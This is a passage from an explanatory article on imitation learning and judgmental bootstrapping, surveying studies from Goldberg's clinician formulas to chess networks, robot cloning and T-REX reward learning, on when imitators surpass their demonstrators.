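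Šuc, Bratko and Sammut, in *Learning to Fly Simple and Robust* (2004), tried the method on a simulated training aircraft. The pilots flew a circuit through eight square "windows" in the sky and landed, all in calm air. The researchers then tested ten clones that had completed this circuit in conditions missing from the traces. To pass, a clone had to land successfully and fly through at least five windows, missing any others by less than 100 feet. All ten passed in turbulence, and eight passed on a new flight plan that included a climbing right turn.

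These ten clones had already worked on the original circuit, so the figures do not show how often the method produces a good clone. People also had to choose which quantities made up the trajectory, and the airspeed rule was still closely tied to the original flight plan.

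## Where else have imitators surpassed their demonstrators?

By 1970, psychologists had found a similar effect in expert judgment. When they fitted a simple formula to experts' judgments of a set of cases, the formula often predicted the real outcomes better than the experts did. This is usually called judgmental bootstrapping. Like a behavioral clone, the formula learns only from the expert's decisions, not from the correct answers.

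### A formula fitted to a clinician

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used data from 29 clinical psychologists who had each rated the same 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only the patients' scores on the MMPI, a standard personality questionnaire. Every patient already had a clear diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis, so Goldberg could check the ratings. For each psychologist, he found the weighted sum of the 11 MMPI scores that best matched that psychologist's ratings. He then compared the validity of the psychologist's ratings with that of the formula, where validity means correlation with the actual diagnoses.

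The formula was more valid than the psychologist in 25 of the 29 cases where Goldberg compared the two, but the average gain was small, from 0.28 to 0.31. When Goldberg built each formula from a seventh of the patient cases and tested it on the rest, it was still more valid in 79% of the comparisons, so the advantage did not depend on testing the formulas on the cases used to build them.

An equation shows where the gain came from. A psychologist's validity is

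*G R*ₑ *R*ₛ + *C* √(1 − *R*ₑ²) √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

where *R*ₑ measures how well a weighted sum of the scores can predict the diagnosis, and *R*ₛ how well one can predict the psychologist's ratings. *G* is the correlation between those two sets of predictions. *C* is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained, so it captures any real insight that a weighted sum misses. The formula never departs from its own weights, so its validity is simply *G R*ₑ, and its advantage over the psychologist is

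*G R*ₑ (1 − *R*ₛ) − *C* √(1 − *R*ₑ²) √(1 − *R*ₛ²).

With Goldberg's average values, the formula gained about 0.072 (the first term) by being consistent and lost about 0.046 (the second term) because some of the psychologists' departures from their usual weights were correct. The second term is similar to the approximation error of a regression tree.

Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists. This average had a validity of 0.35, higher than that of the typical formula fitted to one psychologist's ratings. A formula fitted to the average had a slightly lower validity, 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so the formula had little left to remove.

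### Would any consistent rule do?

A formula that beats an expert may not have captured much of the expert's skill. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reported that even formulas with random weights did better than real judges. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, tested this on 847 candidates for management jobs. Psychologists had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and combined the ratings into an overall judgment. Yu and Kuncel compared these judgments with supervisors' ratings of the candidates' job performance.

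They then replaced the overall judgment with a weighted sum, using weights drawn at random between 0 and 0.5. One version applied the same weights to every candidate, and another drew new weights for each candidate. They ran each version 10,000 times. The table gives the correlations with job performance, averaged over the runs for the random weights:

| Way of combining the seven ratings | Company A | Company B, sample 1 | Company B, sample 2 |
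|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists' judgment | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| New random weights for each candidate | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Same random weights for every candidate | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best-fitting weights | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The consistent random weights beat the psychologists in 77% of the runs at Company A and in every run for both samples from Company B. Consistency therefore accounts for a lot, but it can't be the whole explanation. The random weights were all positive, so they included some useful knowledge about hiring: a better rating should count in a candidate's favor. The best-fitting weights also did better than the random ones, although Yu and Kuncel fitted and tested them on the same candidates, which overstates how well they would do on new ones.

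Arbitrary weights are probably less likely to work in a controller than in a hiring formula, because poor weights may make a pole balancer drop the pole rather than just put some candidates in the wrong order.

### Chess players below a rating cap

The clearest recent example comes from chess. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three neural networks to imitate players in games from the website Lichess. The players' ratings were capped at 1000 for one network, 1300 for another and 1500 for the third. The networks learned to predict the written record of a game one character at a time, and they never received the rules, the players' ratings or a picture of the board.

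Such a network gives a probability for each possible continuation, and a setting called the temperature, τ, controls how it chooses among them. At a temperature of 1, it samples from the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favor the most probable options, usually by raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling. If three moves have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 78%, 20% and 2%. At 0.001, the network nearly always plays its top choice.

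At that lowest temperature, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 in games against the chess program Stockfish. The first network was therefore rated nearly 500 points above the best player it had learned from, a gap at which the stronger side normally scores more than 90%. The network capped at 1500 did not surpass its cap.

This experiment comes close to the test that nobody ran on the flight clones, because the same network can either draw its moves at random in the learned proportions (a temperature of 1) or always take the most common one (a temperature of 0). Zhang and colleagues found that the networks surpassed their players only at low temperatures. They also proved that a perfect imitator can't surpass its best player at a temperature of 1 if every player is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position. It plays as if it picked a player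 at random before each move, so its expected result is the average of the players' results, which can't be higher than the best one.

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move in 100 games by the network capped at 1000. Playing at the lowest temperature instead of 1 raised this chance by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Their explanation is that a weak player may play reasonably well until one serious blunder, and different players blunder in different ways.

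They suggest that the third network failed to improve because its players were too alike. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player does not resemble an error-prone 2000 player in the same way. The players' choices in common positions did vary less as the rating cap rose, but this measure leaves out most of the middlegame, where positions rarely repeat. A pattern across three networks is also weak evidence for a general rule.

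### Pooling many people

The chess networks learned from many players, while each Cessna clone learned from one pilot. Combining many players' games can correct a mistake that one player makes consistently, which cleaning up that player's record alone cannot do. Suppose five players each always make a mistake in a different position. A clone of any one of them will repeat that player's mistake every time, but a clone of all five that takes the most common move will play all five positions correctly, because four of the five players choose the right move in each.

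Zhang and colleagues proved that low temperatures can help both with a single expert who sometimes chooses at random and with several experts who are each good at different things. But they did not train a network on one person's games, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from removing lapses and how much from outvoting individual players' habits.

Pooling demonstrators is also less risky in chess than it was with pilots. The program learned each flight control separately, so it could mix different pilots' methods, whereas a chess move is a single decision. The network also receives the whole game so far, so it can continue a plan already under way.

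Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, studied pooling with simulated experts who wrote short paragraphs of facts about fictional people and places. Each expert had some facts right and some wrong. The researchers trained language models on the paragraphs and then tested them on the true facts. They distinguish three ways in which a model can surpass every expert:

- **Denoising** is the majority vote again. With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. The wrong answers were scattered, so the right one still won the vote.
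- **Selection** can work even when most people share the same misconception, provided that people write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% in the other's, and each field's specialist writes 80% of the text about it. Each person averages 60% across the two fields. A model that reproduces the text in proportion is right 78% of the time, without any vote.
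- **Generalization** means combining facts that no single expert had together. A model with a billion parameters answered 34% of such questions, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. This rose above 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate fact first, which Abreu and colleagues point out turns the problem back into selection.

Only denoising corresponds to the clean-up effect. Selection and generalization need demonstrators who know different things, so they could not explain how a clone of one pilot outflew that pilot. Zhang and colleagues state that even with many demonstrators, denoising removes errors but gives no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

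### Clones that stayed far behind

Behavioral cloning does not always produce these gains. In *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games*, Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki (2020) trained neural networks to play twelve games from screen images. They scored the clones on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the human average. The best clone, for the Atari game Q*bert, reached about 41%. The clone for Ms. Pac-Man reached 5%, and those for Video Pinball and Downwell did worse than random play.

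Part of the gap between the clones and humans comes from the human baseline used for comparison. For the Atari games, the "human average" was the average of the top 5% of recorded human games, a much harder target than a typical player's score. For the six modern games, the clones learned from only an hour of play, half from each of two people. But the gap was large even where the demonstrations were as good as possible. In one Doom scenario, all three players got the highest possible score in every recorded game, and their clones still averaged only between 4 and 11, against a human average of 20.9.

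The effect of temperature was also reversed. Kanervisto and colleagues found that drawing actions at random in the learned proportions worked better than always taking the most probable one. They don't explain why, but a likely reason is that these clones chose a new action many times a second. Always taking the most probable action works well only if each choice corresponds to a real decision by the player. If a player presses "jump" in only a few of the frames before a gap, "don't jump" is the most common action in each frame, and a clone that always takes the most common action never jumps.

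### Robots and language models in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on robots mostly treats human inconsistency as a problem to fix rather than something cloning will clean up by itself. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues that the standard method trains robots to imitate people's mistakes, and proposes a method for inferring what people meant to do. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) describes the main aim of imitation as reproducing the expert's behavior.

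*What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) deals with people who steer robot hands remotely. It argues that the quality of beginners' demonstrations limits how well the robot performs, and that good demonstrations are consistent from trial to trial. This consistency has to appear in the data the robot receives. If an operator reacts to a cue on the display that the robot's sensors don't pick up, careful demonstrations look erratic in the data, and averaging would remove a useful response instead of an error.

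The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that clones of human demonstrations have solved tasks that competing trial-and-error methods could not. It therefore recommends checking the data and training choices when a clone fails before blaming imitation itself. It still lists mixed strategies and drift away from the demonstrated situations as ways cloning can fail.

Results from chess may not carry over to robots, partly because of drift. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, errors can grow exponentially when actions are continuous, such as motor forces, unlike in discrete tasks such as writing text. Robots can still beat people on particular measures, such as speed. *SAIL* (2025) is a method for making robots perform learned tasks faster than they were demonstrated. As with the crane operators, being faster does not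 make a robot more reliable.

For language models, the demonstrator is often another model. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) treats a large teacher model as a noisy expert that occasionally makes mistakes. The paper's solution is on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own text and the teacher gives feedback on it, instead of the student copying the teacher's finished answers. This is close to DAgger, where the demonstrator labels the situations that the clone has reached.

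### Passing the demonstrator by other means

Other methods start from demonstrations but add information the recordings do not contain, so their successes are not examples of the clean-up effect, even when papers describe them as imitation that beats the demonstrator.

| Method | What it needs that plain imitation lacks |
|---|---|
| Learning a reward from ranked demonstrations | A ranking, and an environment to practice in |
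| Learning a reward from a clone with added noise | An environment to run the clone and practice in |
| Improving a clone by reinforcement learning | A score for its behavior, and an environment to practice in |
| Training a language model on preferences | A rater to judge the student's answers |

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced the first of these methods, called T-REX. It begins with demonstrations ranked from worst to best. A neural network learns to give each situation a reward, so that better demonstrations have higher totals. If two demonstrations have total rewards *J*₁ and *J*₂, the predicted probability that the second is better is

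exp(*J*₂) / (exp(*J*₁) + exp(*J*₂)).

Training adjusts the rewards until these predictions match the ranking. A second program then learns the task by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error aimed at raising the reward. Suppose the demonstrations show a robot walking 10, 20 and 30 meters, ranked from worst to best. A clone learns to walk roughly as the robot did, while T-REX can learn that farther is better and then train the robot to walk 60 meters.

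Brown and colleagues report that T-REX often performed more than twice as well as the best demonstration on simulated robots and Atari games. In the robot tests, the demonstrations came from a program at successive stages of its training, and the researchers ranked them by their true scores. A person's ranking would probably be less accurate, but T-REX also worked when the ranking contained a good deal of error.

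*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) removes the need for human rankings. Its method, D-REX, trains an ordinary clone and adds increasing amounts of noise to its actions. More noise should make the clone do worse, so the noise levels provide the ranking. This requires a reasonably good clone, because noise would not make a useless one much worse.

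A program that can measure success directly does not need to infer a reward. Morales and Sammut (2004) applied this approach to flying in *Learning to Fly by Combining Reinforcement Learning with Behavioural Cloning*. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) claims that any work aiming to surpass an expert needs an environment to practice in. The chess networks are a counterexample, because they surpassed the players they imitated without playing any games during training. However, they could only remove those players' mistakes, while a program that practices can discover moves that none of its demonstrators made.

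For language models, a rater can take the place of the environment. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) trained student models over several rounds on the answers a rater preferred, whether the teacher or the student had written them. One student, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, began with an average rating of 3.28 against the teacher's 4.86 and had almost caught up by the start of the second round. Another, Mistral 7B Instruct, improved to 4.13 but stayed below the teacher's 4.66. GPT-4o wrote the teacher's answers and rated all the answers, so the ratings may partly measure how closely a student matched GPT-4o's own preferences.
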